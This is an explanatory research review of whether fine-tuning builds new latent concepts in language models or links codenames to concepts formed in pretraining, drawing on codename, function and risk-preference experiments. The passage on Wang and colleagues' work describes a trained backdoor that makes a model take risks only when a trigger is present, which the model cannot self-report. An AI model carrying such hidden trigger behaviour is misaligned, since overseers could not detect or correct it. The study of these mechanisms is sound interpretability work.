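# Can fine-tuning create new latent concepts, or only point to ones formed in pretraining?

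## Background: latent concepts, fine-tuning and the question

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large amount of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the same model further on a much smaller set of chosen examples to give it a style, a skill or some new information. Sometimes those examples share an underlying cause that is never stated. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on such examples. Afterwards, the models could often name the unstated cause, such as the city a codename stood for, the bias of a coin or the rule a function followed.

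A latent concept, or latent variable, is a quantity or category that explains the training data without appearing in it. Researchers disagree about whether a model that learns one during fine-tuning has built something new or only attached a new name to a concept it already had. The sceptical view is that fine-tuning forms only "thin wrappers" around what the model learned in pretraining, a phrase that *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) takes from several earlier studies.

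### From text to activations

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, each vector has 12,288 numbers and the stack has 96 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information from earlier positions in the text into each token's vector, so the vector for "bank" can reflect that "river" appeared a few words before. A small network then processes the result. Both steps add their output to the incoming vector, so each token has a single running sum that passes through all the layers. After the last layer, the model uses the final vector to score every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

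The numbers in these running vectors are the model's activations, and they change with every input. The weights are the numbers in the layers' matrices, and they change only during training. A representation is a pattern in the activations that encodes something. A readout is any later part of the model that uses this pattern to compute an output. The representation of Paris presumably has many readouts, since a model can use it to name the city's country, river or food.

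Most researchers look for concepts as directions in activation space. An activation v is then roughly a weighted sum, v ≈ β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed vector for one concept and each β measures how much of that concept is present. The activation for a sentence about a wet afternoon in Paris would have large weights on rain and Paris, and almost no weight on chess. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on the assumption that concepts are directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak version of this assumption, in which some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, in which nearly all of them are. The weak version is safer because directions drift between layers and languages.

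Some concepts are better described as regions of activation space than as directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, modelled the activations of two small open models as up to 32,000 regions. Each region has a centre and ten directions along which the activations near it vary, and a broad theme such as emotions covers several neighbouring regions. If concepts are regions, fine-tuning could place a codename at a point that no earlier word occupied, within a group of neighbouring regions that pretraining had already formed.

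### Two ways to test for a concept

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. To probe for "metal", a researcher collects activations from sentences about metals and from sentences about other things, then fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·v + b), a number between 0 and 1, is high when the activation vector v comes from a sentence about metals and low otherwise. If the probe also works on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a simple form, though the model may not use it.

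To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers add a multiple of the concept's vector d to the activation v while the model runs, giving v + αd, and see whether the output changes in the way expected for that concept. A vector used this way is called a steering vector. For a region with centre μ, Shafran and colleagues instead move the activation part of the way to the centre, giving (1 − α)v + αμ.

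*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the usual interpretation of both tests. It argues that a direction tracks statistics of the model's likely answers, and that steering changes the distribution of those answers. The direction resembles a human concept only to the extent that the human label matches the model's own grouping. If so, a successful probe for silver is weaker evidence of a stored concept of silver than it seems. Running the same probe before and after fine-tuning would still show a change in whatever the direction represents.

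### What fine-tuning changes

Pretraining and fine-tuning both use gradient descent. The model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so the loss is higher when the probability is lower. Gradient descent computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The procedure doesn't refer to concepts, so a new concept, or a link to an old one, forms only if the steps that lower the loss lead to it.

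Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Pretrained weights Φ₀ become Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where ΔΦ contains as many numbers as the model itself, 175 billion for GPT-3. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method that trains far fewer numbers, and many of the experiments on latent concepts use it. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA keeps W fixed and learns a correction BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The layer then computes Wx + BAx instead of Wx. B is initially zero, so training starts from exactly the pretrained model. For a square matrix of width 12,288, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while rank-4 LoRA adjusts 98,304.

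The rank is easiest to understand at r = 1. A is then a single row a, B is a single column b, and BAx equals (a·x)b. The adapter computes one number, a·x, from its input and adds that multiple of the fixed vector b. When a·x hardly varies between inputs, the adapter is in effect a steering vector. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports adapters that behave almost exactly like this.

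Such small corrections are often enough. When Hu and colleagues adapted GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries, rank 1 gave 73.4% accuracy and rank 64 gave 73.5%. In the layer they examined, the correction mostly amplified directions that were already in W but that pretraining had left weak. This partly supports the sceptics, but pretraining had prepared the model well for these tasks, and Hu and colleagues did not expect a small rank to be enough for, say, a language absent from pretraining. Low rank also doesn't rule out new mechanisms, because it limits how many directions one correction can write to, while the whole computation also depends on the nonlinear steps between one layer's correction and the next.

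### Inductive out-of-context reasoning

In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses "out-of-context reasoning" for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires nontrivial reasoning, but none of that reasoning appears in the preceding text. In some cases, the model combines two facts it knows when it answers. For example, to immediately name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, a model must get from Swift to 1989 and from 1989 to Camilo José Cela. In inductive cases, the model infers one hidden thing from many separate training examples, and part of that inference arguably happens during training.

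Treutlein and colleagues give a formal definition. Let z be a latent state from a set Z of possible states. One function, φ_T, generates training documents d₁, …, dₙ from z, and another, φ_E, generates test questions Q from the same z. The questions differ in form from the documents, and a model can answer them well only by combining z with skills or knowledge from pretraining. The test prompt contains no training documents.

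In an invented example, z is silver and its codename is "Sample 614". Each training document makes one comparison: Sample 614 is denser than copper, is less dense than lead, melts at a higher temperature than aluminium, or melts at a lower temperature than gold. No single comparison identifies silver, but together they rule out almost every other metal. The test questions ask for the chemical symbol of Sample 614, or which place in a race earns a medal made of it.

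A right answer is weak evidence by itself, because a model might answer "silver" when asked about any unnamed metal. So the usual baseline in *Connecting the Dots* is the probability of the same answer when the question contains the wrong codename.

### Four things fine-tuning might do

The model might memorise the comparisons and complete the training sentences without representing Sample 614 as any particular metal. Or fine-tuning might point to an existing concept, by linking "Sample 614" to the representation of silver formed in pretraining.

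If the documents instead describe a metal as dense as lead that melts in the hand like gallium, no familiar metal fits, but the model already has features for density and melting point. Training only has to set them to an unusual pair of values, which is recombining. Finally, the documents might sort hundreds of alloys by a score computed from their ingredients with an arbitrary formula that matches nothing anyone has written about metals. To predict a new alloy's score, the model may have to form a variable for the score, along with readouts that use the variable, which is constructing.

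The frozen-model test bears on all four. Every weight stays fixed, and gradient descent adjusts only a vector that the researchers add to the activations, often just at the codename. Any effect the vector has therefore comes through machinery the model already had. Wang and colleagues ran the test on single layers of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) describe a similar method in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. It trains only the embedding of an invented word, which is the vector the model looks up for that word. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that models can then explain the new word in ordinary English.

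| Fine-tuning might | Untrained questions | Internal activity | Frozen-model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorise | No better than the baseline | Nothing at the codename tracks z | The vector fails on untrained questions |
| Point | Right wherever the model is right about silver by name | A probe for silver, fitted to the pretrained model, responds to the codename | The vector succeeds |
| Recombine | Right where the answer follows from the old features; no familiar name to give | Probes for the old features respond, in a combination that matches no known thing | The vector succeeds |
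| Construct | Right only where training has formed or connected a readout | A probe finds z in the fine-tuned model and not in the pretrained one | The vector fails, although training the weights succeeds |

Real experiments are harder to classify than the cases in the table. A model could memorise the documents and infer z from them only when asked a question, and it would still get untrained questions right. Treutlein and colleagues argue against this possibility by comparing fine-tuning with prompting. They put up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt and asked for answers without written reasoning. On every task, the model did worse than after fine-tuning. If a model cannot infer z from documents in its prompt, it is unlikely to infer z from documents it has memorised. The argument is good but not conclusive, because fine-tuning used thousands of examples and nobody tried to optimise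 the prompts, though going from 10 documents to 200 barely helped.

Success in the frozen-model test shows that the pretrained weights can express z when the right vector is added, but it leaves open whether the pretrained model used a representation of z when reading ordinary text. Gradient descent searches thousands of dimensions for any vector that works, and the one it finds may move the activations to values that ordinary text never produces. Wang and colleagues compared their learned vectors with a natural candidate, the average activation for the real name minus the activation for the codename. The two had very little in common, and training again from a different random start gave a different vector.

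Failure is even harder to interpret. The vector may have been added at the wrong layer, or z may require different vectors in different contexts. Failure suggests that fine-tuning constructs a new concept only if training the weights succeeds on the same data and a probe then finds a variable that was absent before.

Researchers can also compare the full set of a model's concepts before and after fine-tuning. In models that handle images as well as text, *Analyzing Fine-tuning Representation Shift for Multimodal LLMs Steering* (2025) found that many concepts in the fine-tuned model were old concepts plus a shift vector, while others had changed completely. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) pairs concepts in a base model with nearby concepts in its fine-tuned version, which leaves some unpaired. Fine-tuning may have created these unpaired concepts, although a poor measure of distance would also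 leave some concepts unpaired.

### What would count as new

A pretrained model will write a story about Gandalf as a Martian pirate if asked, although its training text probably never put the three together. If a new combination of old parts counts as a new concept, then models form new concepts all the time without fine-tuning. But if only new parts count, we may never find a new concept, since almost anything can be broken down into something older.

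Geometry does not settle whether a concept is new. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that models represent far more features than their activations have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. If the existing directions already span the space, every possible vector is a weighted sum of them, including the vector for a concept that everyone would call new. A vector stands for a particular concept, such as silver, because of what the later layers do with it.

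The question therefore has to be about readouts, and about a particular variable in a particular model. Suppose a model learned a variable z in fine-tuning and can use it on questions unlike its training data. The test is whether the pretrained model, with all its weights fixed, could have given the same answers if its activations were changed in the right way. If it could, fine-tuning pointed to an existing concept or recombined existing ones, and probes for known concepts can help to tell which. If it could not, and the fine-tuned model contains a variable that tracks z and changes the answers when altered, then fine-tuning constructed that variable. The result may differ between variables, such as a city and a coin.

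## The case that fine-tuning points to existing concepts

The Locations task in *Connecting the Dots* provides the most intuitive evidence that fine-tuning points to existing concepts. Treutlein and colleagues replaced the names of five famous cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with codenames made of the word "City" and a random five-digit number. Each training example asked for the distance or compass direction between a hidden city and a named one, such as the distance between City 50337 and Sydney (16,900 km). The named cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't infer its location from a close neighbour. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that they wouldn't exactly match any figures the model had memorised in pretraining. They fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, each with its own codenames, wording and order of examples.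 Each copy was trained once on 25,225 examples, 5,045 per hidden city.

Distances to known cities are enough to locate a hidden one. The distance to Sydney puts City 50337 on a circle around Sydney, the distance to a second city narrows the circle to at most two points, and a third distance usually leaves one. If u is the direction from the Earth's centre to the hidden city, c is the direction to a known city (both unit vectors) and R is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km, the distance over the surface is R·arccos(u·c). Only u is unknown, and latitude and longitude determine it. But a model could find u and predict every distance correctly without connecting the codename to the name Paris, or to the city's country or cuisine.

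The fine-tuned models did make that connection, though not reliably. For far cities not seen in training, their distance estimates were off by 283 km on average. When asked in free form which city the codename stood for, they gave the right name 56% of the time, compared with 20% for picking one of the five cities at random. They also did well on multiple-choice questions in which the wrong options were capitals of neighbouring countries or other cities in the same country. On questions about typical food, they put 57% of their probability on the right dish when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The food questions are the most informative, because the model has to link the codename to a country and the country to a dish, and no fine-tuning example mentioned the country or the dish. The models' knowledge of food must have come from pretraining, and fine-tuning somehow linked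 the codename to it.

An earlier result makes it plausible that the model already had a concept of Paris to which fine-tuning could attach the codename. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of many thousands of places through Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, and fitted linear probes to the activations. The probes recovered the latitude and longitude of places left out of the fitting, well enough to draw a recognisable map of the world. The finding and the models are now old, and a probe shows only that the information is present. Still, a model that already holds coordinates for Paris can presumably estimate the distance from Paris to Sydney. If fine-tuning made "City 50337" activate the same internal representation as "Paris", the model's answers about distances would be roughly right, and so would its answers about the city's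 food.

### One missing connection

Defenders of the pointing view turn this into a general argument by dividing the model's work into three stages. The early layers read a string such as "City 50337", the activations then reach a state that represents Paris, and the remaining layers use that state to produce distances, names, dishes and other answers. Ordinary text about Paris has already trained the later layers to use this state before fine-tuning begins, so only the connection from the codename to the state is missing. Each training step strengthens that connection a little, because a stronger connection gives better distances, and after thousands of steps the codename produces the state almost as the real name does.

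On this account, the model's ability to name the city comes from pretraining, not from training on distances. Pretraining had already taught the model to say "Paris" when its concept of Paris is active, which is one of the most useful things a language model can do.

The argument also covers concepts that probably never appeared in pretraining. A model may never have seen the function x − 176, but it can correctly give the function's value at 200, its slope or its inverse when the prompt contains "x − 176". Some pattern of activations must therefore be able to represent x − 176, and fine-tuning on input-output pairs only has to link a codename to that pattern. On this view, we would expect GPT-3.5 to learn functions such as x + 883, as it did in *Connecting the Dots*.

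Learning x − 176 involves recombining concepts rather than pointing to one, because the model had subtraction and 176 but may never have had a single representation of the two together. When the function is written in the prompt, its parts sit at different positions, and attention can fetch the minus sign from one and the number from another. A codename has to supply both parts by itself. The model's ability to discuss x − 176 in a prompt therefore shows that its later layers can work with the parts, which is most of what the argument requires, but it doesn't quite establish that there is one internal state for fine-tuning to target.

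The bigger problem is that the argument risks being true by definition. If every concept a model can discuss counts as already present, then any latent variable that a fine-tuned model can describe in words must have been present before fine-tuning. The claim becomes testable if it is about the model's internal mechanisms, because it then predicts success in the frozen-model test. It also predicts that performance on the training task and the untrained questions should improve together, because both depend on the same connection.

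The results in *Connecting the Dots* fit the second prediction poorly. Models learned the training task much more reliably than they learned to state the latent variable. The gap was widest in an experiment without codenames, where each model trained on outputs from a hidden mixture of two functions. GPT-3.5 reproduced the outputs almost perfectly but did poorly, though better than the baseline, at picking the two functions from a list. If the model produced the outputs by activating its existing concepts of those functions, it is unclear why it had trouble recognising them.

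In Locations, part of the answer may be that the distance task does not require much precision. Brussels is about 264 km from Paris, so moving the codename from Paris to Brussels changes its distance to any other city by at most that much, which is less than the models' average error. A model that had learned Brussels instead of Paris could therefore do about as well in training as the real models did, and would then give the wrong name, country and dish. If this defence of pointing is right, wrong answers should mostly be cities near the right one, which can be checked. The defence does not apply to the mixture of functions, where the outputs were nearly perfect.

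Another possible answer is that fine-tuning makes the model worse at giving other kinds of reply. After 25,000 examples in which every reply is a distance or a direction, a model may be less likely to reply with a name even if the right concept is active. A model could also fit its training data partly through the old concept and partly by memorising, since both reduce the loss. Both answers are consistent with fine-tuning having made a connection to an existing concept, but they imply that it does more than make that connection.

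A comparison with GPT-4 modestly supports the pointing view. With the same data and settings, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on the untrained questions in all four tasks that the researchers ran on both models. Only in Locations did GPT-4 also do better on new examples of the training task, with an average error of about 180 km instead of about 280. In the other three tasks, it fitted the data no better but made better use of what it had learned. One would expect this if models rely mostly on their later layers to answer the untrained questions, and pretraining had given GPT-4 better ones. But the comparison is weak evidence, because OpenAI does not disclose how the two models differ or what its fine-tuning service does to their weights.

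Models could also go from a function to its codename, which is harder to explain with a single connection from codename to concept. Training "City 50337" to bring up Paris does not obviously make Paris bring up "City 50337". If a question lists the candidate codenames, the model can check what each one brings up, so the original connection is enough. Producing the codename without such a list would need a separate path from the concept to the output, which fine-tuning would have to create because the codename meant nothing before.

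### Looking for the connection in Gemma

GPT-3.5's weights are not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can look for the connection in them. Wang and colleagues looked for it in the open model Gemma 3 12B, using four tasks: Locations, Functions, and two about risk. In the simpler risk task, the model learned to consistently choose the riskier (or the safer) of two options in made-up scenarios. The data never labelled the options as risky or safe, and the researchers tested whether the model would then describe itself as a risk-taker. The other risk task added a backdoor by training the model to take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger.

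They trained LoRA adapters of rank 64 on only the small networks that follow attention. One version had adapters in every layer. The other adapted a single matrix in one layer, which made it much easier to see what had changed. The single adapter was enough, but the best layer for it depended on the task. On the simpler risk task, an adapter anywhere between about layer 20 and layer 30 did as well as adapters in every layer, and layer 22 was best. The best layer was 2 for the function 3x + 2 and 15 for a codename that stood for Tokyo. For the codename, only layers 14 to 16 had a clear effect, so the evidence is weaker for cities than for functions or risk.

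The researchers then examined the adapter's correction, which could in principle be different for every token. They recorded it for the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. They compared all 780 pairs of these 40 vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite ways and close to 0 when they are unrelated. On the three tasks they plotted, which leave out the backdoor, the similarity had an absolute value close to 1 for nearly every pair, so the adapter was using about one of the 64 independent directions it had room for.

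If the adapter amounts to one direction, adding that direction alone to the original model should reproduce the adapter's effect. Wang and colleagues tested this by extracting the direction, either as the main axis of variation among the correction vectors or as their average after scaling each to length 1, and using it in place of the adapter. For 3x + 2, the extracted vector gave the model some ability to answer questions about the function that it hadn't been trained to answer. In early layers the vector could match the adapter, but its results varied more and it generalised less well, so something in the adapter's remaining variation evidently mattered.

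The risk direction also had an interpretable meaning. The researchers multiplied it by the matrix that turns final activations into scores for words, to see which words it promoted. The vector from the model trained to be safe promoted "cautious", "cautions" and "lowering", words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian, and the seemingly unrelated "clarinet". A direction that promotes caution in several languages looks like it formed during pretraining. The Tokyo vector promoted fragments such as "teger" and "URI", and nothing related to Japan. That isn't strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning points to existing concepts, because the method assumes that a vector in the middle of the model already has the format of the output, and a city's representation at layer 15 may not.

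The decisive test kept the model frozen and used no adapters. Wang and colleagues instead added a trained vector, at the codename for the city and function tasks and at the last token before the answer for the risk task. On all but the backdoor task, the vectors did as well as the adapters or better on questions they weren't trained on. In the function task, adding these few thousand numbers at one place in an otherwise unchanged model let it discuss a function, even though the training examples showed only the function's inputs and outputs.

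Their "fuzzy hypothesis", based on this result, is that the pretrained model already represents the latent concept, and that circuits for many different tasks already use that representation. On this view, training an adapter and training a vector are two ways to find a push that moves the activations towards the representation. All those circuits then respond, including the ones that training never exercised. In the three-stage picture, the vector is the missing connection, and everything after it was already in place.

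The case is very strong for the readouts. Because the model was frozen, its ability to put a function into words must have come from pretraining. If a vector only exploited a quirk of the model to produce the right numbers, there would be no reason to expect it to produce the right definition too.

It is less clear how far the result carries over to City 50337. Each of Wang and colleagues' models had one city or one function to learn, so an adapter could succeed by adding the same vector to every input, and the Trafalgar comparison suggests that the vectors it added did lie along the same line. GPT-3.5 learned five cities at once, and the baseline in *Connecting the Dots* penalises a model that gives the same answer for every codename, so a constant vector would fail. GPT-3.5 had to add different vectors for different codenames, which means that fine-tuning had to teach it to tell the codenames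 apart as well as which vector to add for each. In the frozen-model experiments, the researchers made that distinction themselves by adding the vector only at the codename.

The backdoor task is a reason not to read too much into a vector that works. A single fixed vector, added at the same position whether or not the trigger was present, made the model choose risky options with the trigger and safe ones without it, with close to 100% accuracy on new examples. Wang and colleagues' preliminary explanation for how an unconditional vector produces conditional behaviour is that it changes the attention queries at the last token. If the trigger is in the prompt, the last token then attends to it and receives information that favours risk. When they restored the original queries in all layers, the trigger lost its effect. But neither the vector nor the adapter made the model able to report that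 it had a backdoor. Both produced the trained behaviour through machinery from pretraining, without making the general concept available to the rest of the model.

### Vectors that do not match

The mismatch described in the background section is hard to reconcile with this hypothesis. If fine-tuning points a codename at an existing representation, the learned vector should resemble the difference between the real name's activation and the codename's, such as "London" minus "City 12345" or "divide_by_four" minus a random string. Adding this difference in early layers works on the untrained questions, but training produces quite different vectors, which also vary from run to run.

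The detailed comparison, which covers functions but not cities, is stronger evidence against the hypothesis than low similarity alone would be. A learned vector was no closer to the difference vector for its own function (such as "divide_by_four") than to those for other functions.

The most natural defence is that different vectors can have the same effect, because much of what later layers receive doesn't change their output. Suppose each learned vector is a sum s + r, where s produces the effect and is the same in every run, while r has no effect and is unrelated from one run to the next. If S and N are the lengths of s and r, the similarity between the vectors from two runs is S² / (S² + N²). When r is three times as long as s, the similarity is only 0.1, even though both vectors have the same effect.

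The training set-up makes this fairly believable. Each run started from a random vector of length 1, and two random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The researchers didn't use weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks values that do little to reduce the loss, so nothing removed the random start. Their optimiser, a version of Adam, also rescales the step for each coordinate, so coordinates keep moving even when they barely affect the loss. But if training made the vectors much longer than 1, the random start is only a small part of the final vector and can't explain much of the mismatch.

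One way to test this defence is to average the vectors from many training runs. If s is common to all of them, averaging should preserve it while the unrelated parts largely cancel. The average should then work at least as well as a single vector of the same length, and it should point partly towards the difference vector. A more direct test would add two dissimilar vectors in separate forward passes and check whether the activations a few layers later have become similar to each other and to those that the real name produces. If they have, both vectors lead to the same existing representation. If they stay different all the way to the answer, the model has several internal states that support the same answers, and it becomes doubtful that training found "the" representation of the concept.

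Even the second outcome would leave the pretrained readouts intact, though it would undermine the more specific claim that fine-tuning attaches a new label to an item already stored. Whether to call the result pointing would then be partly a question of terminology, but it still wouldn't be constructing, because the pretrained weights suffice.

### When every layer can change

The other awkward result is that using adapters in every layer at once gave scores close to zero on the untrained questions in Functions and Locations, while a single adapter in a well-chosen layer did much better. The all-layer adapters worked well on the simpler risk task, so this was not a general failure of large adapters.

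Wang and colleagues suggest that the single adapter does better because it avoids overfitting. It has far fewer parameters, so it can't easily memorize the training examples one by one and has to learn something that explains them all. This is reasonable, and it fits a qualified form of the pointing view, in which the old concept is available and training uses it when there is no easier way to lower the loss. But the qualification is large, because it limits the claim to restricted fine-tuning, and most developers have no reason to train only one matrix in one layer.

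GPT-3.5 succeeded without any restriction that the researchers imposed, but OpenAI's service may well use small adapters of its own. GPT-3.5 is also a different model, and it was trained on more data, with five cities instead of one. A poor choice of learning rate or other settings might also prevent generalisation in a run that would otherwise have pointed to Tokyo.

Constructing a new concept, like overfitting, would lead to failure on untrained questions if training had not connected the new variable to the readouts those questions need. For example, an all-layer adapter might form its own variable for the hidden city's position and its own way of turning that variable into distances, but never connect either to the word "Tokyo". One could tell the cases apart by testing how well the adapter predicts distances to cities it did not see in training. A model that had memorised its training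 data would do badly. If the adapter did well, the next step would be to fit a probe for the hidden city's coordinates.

### Old parts in other kinds of fine-tuning

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) also supports pointing, with experiments that don't involve codenames. It studied small models whose abilities the researchers controlled, such as counting a given letter in a string. When fine-tuning seemed to remove an ability, the ability was usually still there. Fine-tuning had added a small transformation on top of it, called a "wrapper", and a little more training on a related task removed the wrapper and brought the ability back. Models whose pretraining had never included the ability took much longer to acquire it. Fine-tuning could therefore teach a new ability, but only slowly, so speed may be a useful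 sign of whether it is creating something new or using what pretraining formed. However, the experiments tested skills, which differ from hidden variables such as a city's identity.

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, and they often backtrack, breaking off with a word such as "wait" to try another approach. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned for reasoning with its base model. They found a direction in the base model's activations that made the reasoning model backtrack when they added it, but did not have this effect on the base model. So the representation existed before fine-tuning, but the readout that turned it into backtracking did not. In the simple form of the pointing view, the later layers are already complete and only the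 input connection is missing. Here, fine-tuning instead changed what the model did with a direction it already had.

The purest examples of pointing come from training only the embeddings of invented words. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained such words on examples of behaviours including flattery, short answers and wrong answers, then asked the models what the words meant. The models often gave usable descriptions, although the training contained no definitions. As with the functions in Gemma, the ability to describe the words can only have come from pretraining.

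The models also generated synonyms for the new words, and some seemed unrelated in meaning to a human reader but produced the intended behaviour when the researchers put them in a prompt. This suggests that very different inputs can lead a model to the same behaviour, which makes it less surprising that two training runs find different vectors. It also suggests that the concept the model reaches may not be quite the one its human name implies.

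### Whether small adapters favour pointing

Much of this evidence comes from experiments that train only a vector or a word embedding and leave the model's weights fixed. Such training can succeed only by pointing to or recombining what the model already has. These experiments therefore can't show that ordinary fine-tuning, which can change the weights, would also rely on existing mechanisms.

A single-layer adapter has a little more freedom. Its correction is a linear function of values the layer has already computed, so it can combine features that the pretrained model kept apart. But if a variable requires a new nonlinear calculation, such as multiplying two features or comparing one against a threshold, the adapter depends on the frozen layers above it for that calculation. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results adds to the bias toward existing concepts, because it selects the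 layer where the pretrained model's computations are most responsive. For Tokyo, only three layers had any effect.

The low rank does not seem to be the main reason the adapters learned such a simple solution, since rank 64 allowed 64 directions and they used about one. Hu and colleagues' comparison of ranks on GPT-3 also suggests this. Jain and colleagues found wrappers in small models with no low-rank restriction, where fine-tuning could change all the weights. Confining the adapters to one layer matters more than rank, because it rules out new computations that take several steps.

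To compare the methods fairly, researchers could train the same model on the same data in several ways, from a single vector up to full fine-tuning, and stop each run at the same accuracy on new examples of the training task. They could then test every version on the same kinds of questions, none of which appeared in training, and fit the same probes. If full fine-tuning also moved the activations for City 50337 towards those for Paris, the adapters would have been a convenient simplification of what normally happens. If full fine-tuning reached the same accuracy through a different mechanism, experiments that used only adapters would have missed it.

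The choice of latent variable matters at least as much as the choice of method. Treutlein and colleagues picked five of the world's most written-about cities, and the functions in Wang and colleagues' experiments have short definitions that any programmer would recognise. Pretraining had already supplied a representation and a full set of readouts for targets like these, so a model had little need to construct a new variable, even if it could.

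## The case that fine-tuning builds new latent variables

Gradient descent formed every concept that a pretrained language model has. The weights began as random numbers, and a representation of Paris appeared because it made text about Paris easier to predict. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on the same weights, so people who think it can build new latent variables see no reason in principle why concept formation should stop when pretraining ends. If one hidden quantity explains thousands of fine-tuning examples, a variable that tracks it lowers the loss on all of them, so gradient descent can push the weights toward forming one.

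Even a tiny network can learn out-of-context reasoning. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers with a single attention head on an artificial fact-recall task that required deducing implications from associations between concepts. The model learned the task when its output and value matrices were separate but not when they were merged into one, although a single matrix can represent the product of any two. So the ability depended on how gradient descent changed the weights, as well as on what the network could express. This makes it more plausible that fine-tuning can form new latent variables. But a pretrained language model, unlike this small network, already has many concepts, and fine-tuning could use those to solve a task before it forms new ones.

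The argument is more ambitious when applied to many steps of learning instead of one. Both sides accept that a single new pattern may be a simple combination of two old ones. But once the weights contain that pattern, further training can build on it just as it builds on patterns from pretraining. In the invented example of the metals, a model might first form a score for alloys, then a category of alloys with unusually high scores for their price, then a rule about which of those alloys sell well. After enough steps, it could rely on variables that nobody can describe briefly in familiar terms. Developers would then struggle to judge whether those variables were safe, or to train them out, because they wouldn't know how to elicit them.

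Sceptics reply that this describes ordinary learning. Pretraining already finds patterns that no document states, such as the general feel of Victorian poetry, and it is unclear whether to call such a pattern "present" in the training data. The complaint about the word "present" is fair, but the frozen-model test gives the stacking argument a definite meaning. One added vector can probably make the original model behave as if it had taken the first step, since that step only combines old parts. A vector is less likely to work for each further step, because the later steps depend on calculations that the original weights don't perform. If patterns do stack, fine-tuning gradually moves from recombining old parts to building new ones.

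Some evidence suggests that one round of fine-tuning can prepare a model for the next. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o used facts about invented personas from earlier training to interpret later training examples, and it learned those examples faster. However, the earlier material stated the facts explicitly, so the model didn't have to infer a hidden variable first, and the experiment covers only one step. A more direct test would teach a model a codenamed function from its values, then teach it a second codename that stands for the first function applied twice. If the model could reuse the first variable, it should learn the second faster than a model that never saw the first.

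### Functions with random names

Most of the evidence that fine-tuning builds new latent variables comes from the four tasks in *Connecting the Dots* whose hidden variables have no counterpart from pretraining as obvious as the concept of Paris.

| Task | Hidden variable | Training examples | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 19 functions of whole numbers, each with a random six-letter name | 96,000 | 10 GPT-3.5 |
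| Coins | The biases of four coins | 6,000, each used four times | 24 GPT-3.5, 8 GPT-4 |
| Parity Learning | The values (0 or 1) of eight named variables | 32,000 for the GPT models | 10 GPT-3.5, 5 GPT-4, 20 Llama 3 |
| Mixture of Functions | A pair of functions with no name | 6,000, with three input-output pairs in each | 20 GPT-3.5, 10 GPT-4 |

In Functions, each example was a short Python program that imported functions with names such as "kwoats" and printed an output, which the model had to predict. The functions included x + 14, 3x + 2, 7x/4, the remainder after dividing by 3, and a check for whether x is even. About half the examples applied one function to a whole number between −99 and 98. The rest added a number to a function's output, added or subtracted the outputs of two functions, or fed one function's output into another. These used only eight of the 19 functions, so the other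 11 appeared only in the first kind of example.

The researchers then asked the model to define a function in Python, and ran its code to check the answer. They again used the wrong-codename baseline, which would be 1 in 19 for a model that always gave one of the 19 definitions without knowing which name went with which. GPT-3.5 beat this baseline and defined most of the simple functions correctly at least some of the time, though it had trouble with those that both multiply and add. It could also work out an input from an output, pick the codename that matched a definition, and tell whether a function returned whole numbers, fractions or true/false values.

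The model's ability to invert the functions is evidence that it uses machinery from pretraining. Fine-tuning only trained it to go from input to output, and models are generally poor at recalling a memorised pair backwards. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model used what it had already learned about undoing simple functions. If a codename activates something like "add 14", the model can use its existing ability to subtract 14. A variable that fine-tuning had built only for predicting outputs would have no obvious connection to that ability.

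GPT-3.5 did much worse at combining two learned functions. On functions it had seen only one at a time, it beat the baseline by 6% when it had to apply one function to the output of another, and by 20% when it had to add or subtract their outputs. The researchers kept the inputs between −15 and 14 to make the arithmetic easier. They also trained the model on combinations of the other eight functions, because the task was too hard otherwise. Combining two functions is the simplest case of using one learned pattern in a larger calculation, so the result is discouraging for the stacking argument. Weak mental arithmetic doesn't fully explain the result, because GPT-3.5 composed functions better when it saw examples of them in the prompt than after fine-tuning.

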